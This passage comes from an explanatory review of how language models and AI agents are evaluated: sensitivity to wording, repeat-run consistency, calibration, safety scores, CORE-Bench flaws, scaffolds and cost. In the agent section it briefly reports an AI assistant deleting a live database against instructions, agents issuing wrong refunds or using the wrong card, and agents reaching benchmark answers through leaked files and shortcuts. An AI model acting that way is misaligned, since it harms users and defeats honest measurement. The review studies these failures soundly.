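Each figure is the median over the models, so the three groups don't add up to exactly 100%. On TruthfulQA, the typical model got the original wording right for about half of the questions, but got every wording right for fewer than a fifth.

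However, a model that fails one wording out of nine gets the same "brittle" label as a model that fails eight. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each wording right, it would still fail at least one of nine 37% of the time. Some of the brittleness also comes from the experiment. On GSM8K, the human checkers disagreed with the verdict on 2.3% of the pairs, so with six new wordings per question, about one question in eight could include a wording that means something different. Rerunning four models on GSM8K with identical settings also changed the number of correct wordings for 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions. The brittle share of about 20% on that benchmark therefore probably overstates the effect of wording alone, although testing more wordings could only have increased that share.

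A coarser measure is how often the original wording gives the opposite result from most of the others. This happened on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions for the typical model, 11.3% of MMLU questions and 3.4% of GSM8K questions. Sometimes the benchmark recorded a success where most wordings failed, and sometimes the reverse. These errors partly cancel out in a total, which is one reason accuracy can be a decent average but a poor guide to any single question. They are a bigger problem for someone who reads a model's failures to find out what it can't do. Of the GSM8K questions that the typical model failed in the original wording, it solved 28% in most of the other wordings.

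### Is it the wording or luck?

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the model can give two different answers to exactly the same question. To separate this from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times. The researchers then compared how often two answers to a question differed in correctness when the wording was the same and when it was different.

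In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, results differed more often when questions were reworded than when they were repeated unchanged. On TruthfulQA, for example, the small open model Qwen-3 8B's results differed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, so its results had little room to vary.

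Evaluators usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, by repeating one wording of a question. When the four models instead made five attempts, each with a different wording, the chance of at least one success rose by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, and the chance of five successes fell by 0.5 to 11.3 points. An evaluator who only repeats the original question will therefore overestimate how consistent the model is for people who rephrase.

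Zhou (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, ran 16 models five times on each of 100 programming problems without rewording them. Across the whole group, the average success rate and the share of problems with perfectly stable results were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.985. But the average success rate exceeded the share of problems that a model could handle without retries by as much as 17.8 points, and the order of some closely matched models reversed.

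### Close rivals

Faghih and colleagues' study of six benchmarks found the same pattern with reworded questions. They compared pairs of models whose average success over all wordings differed by at most 2 points. Excluding SimpleQA, where nearly every model failed nearly every question, there were 118 such pairs. In 62 of them (53%), one model was better when success on at least one of five wordings was enough, and the other was better when success on all five was required.

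The largest reversal was on MMLU, between LLaMA-3 8B and its successor, LLaMA-3.1 8B. If both models answered 1,000 MMLU questions, each in one randomly chosen wording, their expected numbers of correct answers would differ by at most one, so a developer who upgraded and looked only at the average would notice no difference. But if they answered each question in five wordings, the older model would get about 100 more questions right all five times, while the newer one would get about 93 more right at least once. The newer model is therefore the better choice for someone who can check the answers and ask again, but someone who has to trust the first answer every time should keep the older one.

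Both gaps are clearly larger than chance would explain, with 95% intervals of 6.3 to 13.8 points and 5.8 to 12.8 points. But this pair is the most extreme of 118, and the most extreme result in a large set usually overstates the true difference somewhat.

The 53% figure is also less surprising than it sounds. With two wordings, the chance of at least one success plus the chance of two successes always equals twice the average success rate. So if two models have the same average, one that leads on one measure must trail by the same amount on the other. The rule isn't exact for five wordings, but the tendency is the same, so models with nearly equal averages will often swap places by tiny amounts. Only 11 pairs swapped by more than 2 points on both measures, and in 8 of those the differences were statistically significant in both directions.

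One of the larger swaps in rank was on BFCL, the tool-calling test, where GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal averages. GPT-5.4-Mini led by 9.6 points when all five wordings had to succeed and trailed by 6.8 when one was enough. On the tasks each could solve at all, Qwen needed an average of 1.92 attempts and GPT-5.4-Mini 1.50. Qwen could solve more tasks at least once, but a system built on it would have to make about 28% more calls.

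Ordinary accuracy, measured on the original wording, was no better at separating closely matched models. In 164 pairs, the two models' accuracies were within 3 points of each other. In 40 of those pairs (24%), the more accurate model was the less reliable one, with a smaller share of reliable questions. The difference in that share was significant in 16 of the 40.

Most of these accuracy gaps were too small to be strong evidence of a difference between models. The median gap in these pairs was 1.4 points, while the ordinary formula gives a standard error of roughly 2.6 points for the difference between two models with about 70% accuracy on 634 questions. The reliable shares differed significantly in 89 of the 164 pairs, so they separated many models with nearly the same accuracy. Four models on GSM8K had accuracies within 2.8 points of each other and reliable shares up to 11.1 points apart.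 Evaluators can apparently still use a nearly saturated benchmark to rank models if they ask its questions in more than one way.

### Accuracy and reliability across all the models

The same study contains good evidence for using accuracy. When Faghih and colleagues ranked all the models on a benchmark by accuracy and then by reliable share, the two rankings were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83 to 0.93. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

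Twenty-one models make 210 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.83 means that the two rankings agree on about 192 pairs and disagree on about 18, while a tau of 0.93 means that they disagree on about 7. A buyer comparing two of these models picked at random would therefore nearly always find that the more accurate one was also more reliable. Some of this agreement is built in, because a question counts as reliable only if the model also gets the original wording right. That overlap doesn't matter to a buyer if accuracy costs less to measure and leads to the same choice. Here, accuracy favored the less reliable model mainly when the two models were close.

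It is unclear whether this holds for the best current models. The main comparison covered open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-Mini. None was a leading model of late 2026, and none reasoned at length before answering. Larger models might be less brittle, though size seems to help much more with school mathematics than with misconceptions. From one model to the next larger one in the same family, the average brittle share fell from 28% to 17% on GSM8K (school mathematics), but only from 39% to 34% on MMLU and from 56% to 54% on TruthfulQA (misconceptions).

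The effect of letting a model reason before it answers also depended on the test. When the researchers turned on reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3, the reliable share on GSM8K rose by more than accuracy did in all six. On MMLU, accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points and the reliable share by 10.9. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on MMLU rose by 6.2 points while its reliable share fell by 4.4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have called the change an improvement.

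Asking every question in eight wordings requires eight times as many answers from the model. Faghih and colleagues propose asking half the questions in two wordings each, which requires no more answers than an ordinary run. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this method estimated the average success rate, and the shares of questions with one or two successes, to within 5 points at least 95% of the time. It did not reach that accuracy on MATH-500, which had only 106 questions. The method can show roughly how brittle a model is, but it is much less useful for choosing between close rivals, because the shares of questions they answered reliably typically differed by only 3.8 points.

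### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, did include the leading models among the 18 it tested. Its name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of expert questions, but its own 544 questions are meant to be easy for people. One shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four closely related questions.

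*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a strict measure on which a model passes a family of four questions only by answering each one correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with four attempts they could solve every family. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%, so the spread between them grew from 2 points to 12. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both measures, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict one, so in this case the most accurate model was also the most reliable.

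The fall from 97% to 86% suggests that the leading models' mistakes are fairly predictable. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The leaders did far better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. Weaker models were much less predictable, with a gap of up to 80.1 points between the share of questions a model could solve in four attempts and the share it solved every time.

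Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The two main kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so a different mix of questions would have produced different totals. Kelly and colleagues also found that more reasoning time helped models much less with images than with text. A single reliability score for such a test hides this difference, just as a single accuracy score would. A firm that processes only text would learn more from the results on the text questions.

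The test doesn't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A starting question qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Selecting for weaknesses is reasonable in a test of this kind, but it makes the failure rates higher than on a random sample of easy questions. It also puts the models used in the selection at a slight disadvantage.

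The test also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each starting question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' scores. The raters didn't answer each question four times, so nobody knows how many families they would have passed. The comparison between models and people is therefore based mostly on how strange the models' mistakes look.

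The four questions in a family also differ in more than wording. Faisal describes the variants as changing the wording, the objects or the layout while keeping the logic the same. A photograph with nine mugs is harder than one with four, so a model may fail a variant because it is harder. The strict score combines the effects of repeating a question, rewording it and asking a slightly different one. A reader would need separate scores to tell which of these causes most of the failures.

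### When the prompt breaks the marking

A model's score can fall after a change of wording even if the model did no worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using five versions of the prompt. In one version, instructing the models to reason before answering cut the five main models' average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, from 79.6% to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

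The fault was in the marking program, which read only the first character of each response. It marked any response that began with "Let's look at the options" as wrong, whatever its conclusion. Accuracy rose to 75.5% when the researchers searched the same responses for the final answer, and to 80.8% when they had each model add a single letter at the end. An evaluator who had reported the original drop as a lack of robustness would have mistaken a marking error for a weakness in the models.

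The audit also measured each model's spread, the difference between its best and worst accuracy over the other four versions of the prompt. Among ten models trained to follow instructions, spread was not reliably related to size. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, Phi-4-mini had a spread of 8.4 points and Mistral-7B, nearly twice its size, had a spread of 50 points. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a buyer can't assume that the larger of two small models will be steadier.

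Some of these spreads may come from marking problems too. The widest on SST-2 was 91.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason at length. Its worst accuracy must have been below 9% on a test with two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right. It is more likely that the marking program couldn't find the model's answers, or that the model gave none in the required form, than that it misunderstood the reviews. That is still a problem for a company whose software has to read the answers, but better software might solve it.

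### A mean and its fluctuation

Companies that build products on language models seldom control how users phrase a question. They do write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and they revise it often. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, tested how much such revisions matter. They ran models on three multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro) under a series of harmless system prompts, such as "be concise" or "output only the option letter", and reported two figures for each model. The first is its mean accuracy. The second is its fluctuation, the standard deviation of its accuracy from one system prompt to the next:

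σ = √( Σ(Sₜ − μ)² / (T − 1) )

where Sₜ is the model's accuracy under system prompt t, averaged over the three benchmarks, μ is the mean of those accuracies, and T is the number of system prompts. Fluctuation ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points. A model with a mean of 80% would usually score between about 79.4% and 80.6% at the low end of that range, and between about 77.4% and 82.6% at the high end. Song and colleagues advise buyers to decide first how much fluctuation they can accept, and then to choose the model with the highest mean among those that qualify.

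A leaderboard can easily show both accuracy and fluctuation, and a buyer could see from the fluctuation that a 1-point lead might vanish with the next revision of the system prompt. But fluctuation doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. If a new system prompt makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right on a 1,000-question test, accuracy stays the same and fluctuation is zero, even though a tenth of the answers have changed. The counts of reliable and brittle questions would show these changes.

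CreditAudit also converts fluctuation into a grade modeled on credit ratings. The steadiest quarter of the models gets AAA, the next two quarters get AA and A, and the last gets BBB. These grades are relative, so about a quarter of the models will get BBB even if all of them are steady enough for any practical purpose. A model's grade can also fall if steadier models are added to the comparison. The fluctuation itself doesn't depend on the other models, and a buyer can compare it directly with the difference in mean accuracy.

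### What people actually type

All of these experiments use wordings that researchers or language models wrote, and real users may write differently. The new wordings in the study of six benchmarks are fluent, complete English sentences that keep all the information in the original. Real users also make typing errors, leave out details, and refer to things they said earlier in the conversation. Checking that every wording has exactly the same meaning makes the experiment fair, but it removes the vague requests that may give a model the most trouble.

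The experiments also give every wording equal weight. Suppose a model answers four out of five wordings of a question correctly. Its success rate on that question is 80% if people use all five equally often. The rate falls to 40% if 60% of people use the wording that fails, and rises to nearly 100% if hardly anyone does. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting wordings by how often people use them. That would require records of real conversations, and the weights could differ between groups of users. A user who always phrases a request the same way may never notice that the model is sensitive to wording, or may find that it fails every time.

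*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that calling a model reliable makes little sense without saying for whom. It borrows software engineers' definition of reliability, the probability that a system will provide the required service without failure under stated conditions. To apply it, an evaluator would have to describe which tasks a particular group of users brings, how often each task comes up, and how the wording and format vary. Testing on a representative sample of those requests may uncover fewer new faults than a collection of trick questions like Humanity's First Exam, but it gives better evidence of how often the model will fail those users.

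## Agent tests that also measure reliability, cost and harm

When an agent misunderstands a request, it can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. On a benchmark, deleting the database would count as one failed task, the same as if the agent had stopped halfway and changed nothing.

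Rabanser and colleagues cite the Replit case as a reason to measure more than the success rate. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous fields think about reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time, and robustness is whether it keeps working despite small disturbances. Predictability is whether it can signal when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm it does when something goes wrong.

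### Twelve measures

The study turns the four concerns into twelve measures, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Concern | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that would have to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
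| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool names |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
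| | Discrimination | The chance that a random success came with higher confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

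Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes all succeed or all fail by chance, so it would average about 0.2.

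The preprint used a different formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so consistency figures quoted from it are too low. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's current scores, credits four readers with spotting the mistake.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. An agent that states 90% confidence loses 0.81 on a task if it fails and 0.01 if it succeeds. An agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting its true chance of success. The score is one minus the average loss, so an agent that always states 50% confidence scores 0.75 on any benchmark. An agent that is always certain of success gets a score equal to its accuracy, so the Brier score adds little to the success rate for very overconfident agents.

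The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the Brier score, the robustness average and the consistency average. In the consistency average, the two measures of actions share the weight of a single measure.

### How 15 models did

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Tau-bench simulates customer service, and they used its airline tasks, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the remaining 26.

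Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also tested it with instructions reworded in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations, and in runs where tools failed or data arrived in a new format. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and an older model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for broken rules. The researchers blocked three ways agents had been able to get at GAIA's answers: opening a file that contained them, seeing the benchmark's name in file paths, and finding copies of the test online.

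The tracker's scores are averages over the two benchmarks.

| Measure | Range over the 15 agents | Most accurate agent (80.0%) | Least accurate agent (16.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Types of action | 0.77–0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Resources | 0.68–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Faults | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.82–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
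| Prompt | 0.76–0.96 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.43–0.84 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Compliance | 0.67–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Harm severity | 0.39–0.88 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. This matters to a company that has to audit what its agent did. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

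Most agents scored near 1.00 on the test with failing tools, but this is weak evidence that they would handle an unreliable system, because the test was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and finally 70% chance of recovery, before the agent saw any error. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would remain after three retries, so agents would see errors in about 2% of calls.

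Rewording did more damage, as it had with plain questions, and several models lost much more accuracy on GAIA than on tau-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline agent in tau-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often does no harm, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question may run a completely different web search.

Calibration has improved markedly in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has not improved on GAIA, and on tau-bench it remains poor despite some progress. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. On tau-bench, most agents' confidence did not help identify which tasks they had failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A firm that asked staff to check the cases its agent was least sure of would usually have done no better than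 by checking cases at random. Always stating 50% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.75, where higher is better, and nine of the 15 agents scored below that.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort calibration scores as well as accuracy. When the faulty tasks were removed from tau-bench, calibration scores improved for nearly all agents, because an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

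### Why safety stays out of the average

Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on tau-bench. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier set of tests in which some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

The study calculates the safety score as

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation)

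where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose an agent works safely on 99% of tasks and does the worst grade of harm on the rest. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and only one of the 15 agents scored higher. Adding this figure to the average would make the agent look more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the overall score and treat any deterioration in it as a separate, hard limit.

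That solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is an average too. The test is also too small to reliably reveal rare disasters. If an agent does something catastrophic in 1% of runs, there is about a 27% chance that it never does so in 130 runs (five runs of each of the 26 tasks). A buyer would learn more from a list of the severe violations than from a score of 0.99.

The severity labels are also lenient. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10 and was told to reserve ratings of 6 to 8 for serious problems, such as exposing personal data. The formula counts those ratings as medium.

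### CORE-Bench after its scores reached the ceiling

Unlike those two benchmarks, CORE-Bench was close to saturated in the study. The agent has to rerun the code behind a published research paper and report a particular result, such as the highest value in a figure. In the hardest version, the agent gets the code, the data and a short guide, but no instructions for setting up the software.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined the 45 tasks of this version when agents were solving nearly all of them. They used language models to screen the agents' transcripts and checked suspicious cases by hand. Fifteen tasks contained errors: seven had faulty grading, four were unsolvable, three had unclear questions and one had a wrong answer key. Twenty tasks allowed shortcuts, including four of the fifteen with errors. In one task with a shortcut, the agent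 had to name the blue line in a graph and could guess the name because the plotting software always assigns colours in the same order.

Most of these faults had stayed hidden because earlier agents got stuck installing old software and never reached the point where a shortcut or a grading error mattered. On Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public ranking, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 77.8% with automatic grading to 95.5% after people corrected the grades.

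Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10, which left 39. The best agent solved all of them and five others solved 97.4%. With so few tasks, the 95% intervals are wide, from 91.0% to 100% for the best agent and from 86.8% to 99.5% for the others. Twelve agents also took a second test of 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original had not covered, such as physics and engineering. They scored between 84.2% and 100%, so familiarity with the original fields does not fully explain the high scores.

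Accuracy no longer separated the agents, so the researchers then compared them on other measures. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. Five agents also repeated the test five more times and rated their own confidence. They succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. They were less confident when more of their commands had failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether they solved the task.

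This is the opposite of what Rabanser and colleagues saw on tau-bench, where all the agents were overconfident. Anyone who discounted an agent's confidence because of the tau-bench results would have made its calibration worse on CORE-Bench. The CORE-Bench result also shows that calibration can be poor even when accuracy is very high. An agent that always reported 32.1% confidence and succeeded 93% of the time would have a Brier score of about 0.56, far worse than the 0.93 it would get by always reporting certainty.

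### Do more accurate agents behave more consistently?

The two studies seem to disagree. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Nadgir and colleagues found that more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in the number of tokens (pieces of text) they used.

Part of the disagreement comes from the formula for outcome consistency. If an agent has the same chance p of success on every task, its score is (2p − 1)², which is 0.36 at p = 0.8 and 0.81 at p = 0.95. An agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², for the same reason that pass^k has a minimum at each level of accuracy. At the 93% success rate on CORE-Bench, the minimum is 0.74. Agents that approach 100% accuracy must therefore become more consistent by this measure.

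The formula is symmetrical, so agents that nearly always fail also get high scores. The least accurate of the 15 agents scored 0.80 for this reason. The lowest score, 0.55, went to an agent with 50.3% accuracy, where the formula leaves the most room for inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but that is not quite right for this one.

A reader can remove the built-in part by calculating how far an agent's score lies between its minimum and 1. An agent with an accuracy of 80% and a score of 0.85 is (0.85 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 77%, of the way from its minimum to 1. By this rough calculation, the tracker's four most accurate agents are 71% to 80% of the way, and the other eleven are 55% to 73%. So the more accurate agents do seem to be modestly more consistent, beyond what the formula requires.

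The claim that reliability "lags" accuracy also needs qualifying. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92. The scales are also hard to compare, because an agent that solves hardly anything can still score high on consistency and robustness. The better evidence for a lag comes from GAIA, where reliability barely improved over the two years, and Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The two benchmarks can give quite different scores for the same model. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.79 on one and 0.89 on the other.

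Nadgir and colleagues compared five agents, all OpenAI models running in the same software, and they caution that the sample is small. Their result does not rule out a weaker link on harder and more open-ended tasks.

One objection to reliability measures is that they are redundant, because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming to be certain. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues call this argument "correct at the limit but practically vacuous". Agents still fail often on realistic tasks, and developers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Until agents stop failing, it still matters how consistent equally accurate agents are.

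The CORE-Bench results support the objection for outcome consistency, which has little room to vary among agents that succeed 93% of the time. They contradict it for calibration, because agents that succeed this often could justifiably claim to be nearly certain, but these agents reported much lower confidence. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so it is unclear whether the newest models still have this fault.

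Higher reliability scores are also not always better. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent for brainstorming should give different ideas each time, and they advise users to leave out any measure that conflicts with their purpose.

### One model in several scaffolds

An agent's score measures the model and its scaffold together. Nadgir and colleagues ran each of three models in three scaffolds on the corrected CORE-Bench.

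| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |

Of the two newer models, Opus 4.6 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead when each model ran in its developer's own scaffold. The comparison is imperfect because some reasoning settings differed and CORE-Agent allowed five hours per task, while the other scaffolds allowed 45 minutes. However, GPT-5.4 did worst in CORE-Agent despite the extra time.

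Even updating the same scaffold can change a model's accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130. In the newer version, it ran about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much. A leaderboard listing only the model's name would have shown two very different scores for GPT-5.1 with no explanation.

Opus 4.5 tied in the first row because it failed seven tasks in each scaffold, but only one of those tasks was the same, so the results disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. The count alone doesn't show that, because if Opus 4.5 had an 82% chance of solving every task in either scaffold, two runs would disagree on 11 or 12 tasks by luck. The comparison used only one run of each configuration, so it can't separate the effect of the scaffold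 from ordinary variation between runs.

The transcripts are better evidence. Across all three models, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from calculating the wrong quantity, while all 20 of OpenCode's came from running out of time, failing to install software or giving up. The same model also worked differently depending on the scaffold. Opus 4.5 read its answer off a picture of a graph in 3% of cases in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. Agents that fixed a specific fault in the paper's code succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both (96% compared with 68%), so it doesn't seem to arise just because agents rewrite code mainly when a task is hard.

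### Accuracy against cost

Scaffolds that raise accuracy often raise the cost of a run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues therefore argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that evaluators should report the two together. Their later leaderboard plots each agent's accuracy against the cost of its run. An agent is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Anyone who cares only about accuracy and cost can ignore agents off the frontier.

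Kapoor and colleagues introduced the leaderboard with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The table shows the three most accurate agents that Princeton University now lists for three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Cost | On the frontier of these three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (competitive programming) | GPT-5, medium reasoning | 69.1% | $116.63 | Yes |
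| | o4-mini, high | 64.8% | $77.28 | Yes |
| | o4-mini, low | 53.1% | $24.60 | Yes |
| Tau-bench (airline) | o4-mini, high | 56.0% | $11.36 | Yes |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.0% | $42.11 | No |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.0% | $180.49 | No |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | o4-mini, low | 9.2% | $1.74 | Yes |
| | o3, medium | 9.2% | $111.11 | No |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.7% | $625.13 | No |

On USACO, buyers can pay more for higher accuracy. Moving from the cheapest of the three agents to the middle one costs about $4.50 for each extra percentage point, and moving from there to GPT-5 costs about $9 per point. On SciCode, the cheapest agent ties for first place at less than a sixtieth of the cost of the agent it ties with, but a ranking by accuracy alone would show the two as equals. Spending more on the same model did not reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning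 setting lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

The frontier is sounder as a method than these results are. The Princeton team has stopped adding new models to the leaderboard while it works on reliability, so the newest ones listed date from 2025. Prices also change, and they depend on details such as whether a scaffold reuses text it has already sent to the model. On CORE-Bench, which agents looked efficient depended on whether efficiency was measured by tokens or by cost. Small chance differences in accuracy can also move an agent on or off the frontier, so the plot needs error bars as much as a ranking does.

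*The Open Agent Leaderboard* lists a success rate and an average cost per task for each combination of model and scaffold. Four of its top five entries use Claude Opus 4.5, and they range from 62% success at $3.78 per task to 73% at $8.54. The other entry uses Gemini 3 Pro in the same scaffold as the $3.78 entry, and it also reached 62%, at $0.66 per task.

A buyer who can check results cheaply may do better by combining agents than by using any single agent on the frontier. Suppose a firm gives every task to the Gemini agent first and passes the 38% it fails to the agent that scores 73%. If those tasks cost no more than average, the firm pays about $0.66 + 0.38 × $8.54 = $3.91 per task, less than half the price of using the better agent alone, and should solve at least as many tasks. The firm needs a way to recognise failures, and the agents' own confidence is seldom reliable enough for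 this.

### People working with an agent

An agent that solves 97% of benchmark tasks might still be of little help to a researcher, for example if its rare mistakes take hours to fix. Nadgir and colleagues tested whether an agent helps in a small randomized trial. Five people with master's degrees in data science were each given ten papers and tried to reproduce one result from each, using GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI for five papers and no generative AI for the other five. The trial covered 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 50 sessions of up to three hours each.

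People working alone took 2.11 times as long as people with an agent, after adjusting for differences between papers and between people. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without an agent hit the time limit and no session with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

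People with an agent matched the published result in 18 of 25 sessions, and people alone did so in 15. This difference is much smaller than the one in speed and could easily be due to chance. The 72% success rate with an agent is also well below the 97.4% that the same model scored on CORE-Bench at the same reasoning setting, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Nobody had checked in advance whether the results of the ten machine-learning papers could be reproduced. To make the trial more like real work, the researchers included two social science papers that an earlier assessment had rated as less than perfectly reproducible.

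The five participants co-wrote the study and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations may have influenced how fast they worked. The machine-learning papers had all won awards and may have had unusually tidy code. The trial is decent evidence that agents save experienced people time on this kind of work, but it is too small to show how much time they would save in other fields. It also did not measure what people learn about a paper by reproducing it themselves, and Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that this learning may be one reason to do it.

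## Comparisons across many models: where other measures follow accuracy and where they do not

Testing an agent for consistency, calibration and cost as well as accuracy takes many extra runs, which are wasted if a buyer could have predicted the results from accuracy alone. Tables that cover many models show how predictable those results are. A robustness column, for example, adds little unless ranking the models by robustness gives a substantially different order from ranking them by accuracy.

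### HELM's seven measures

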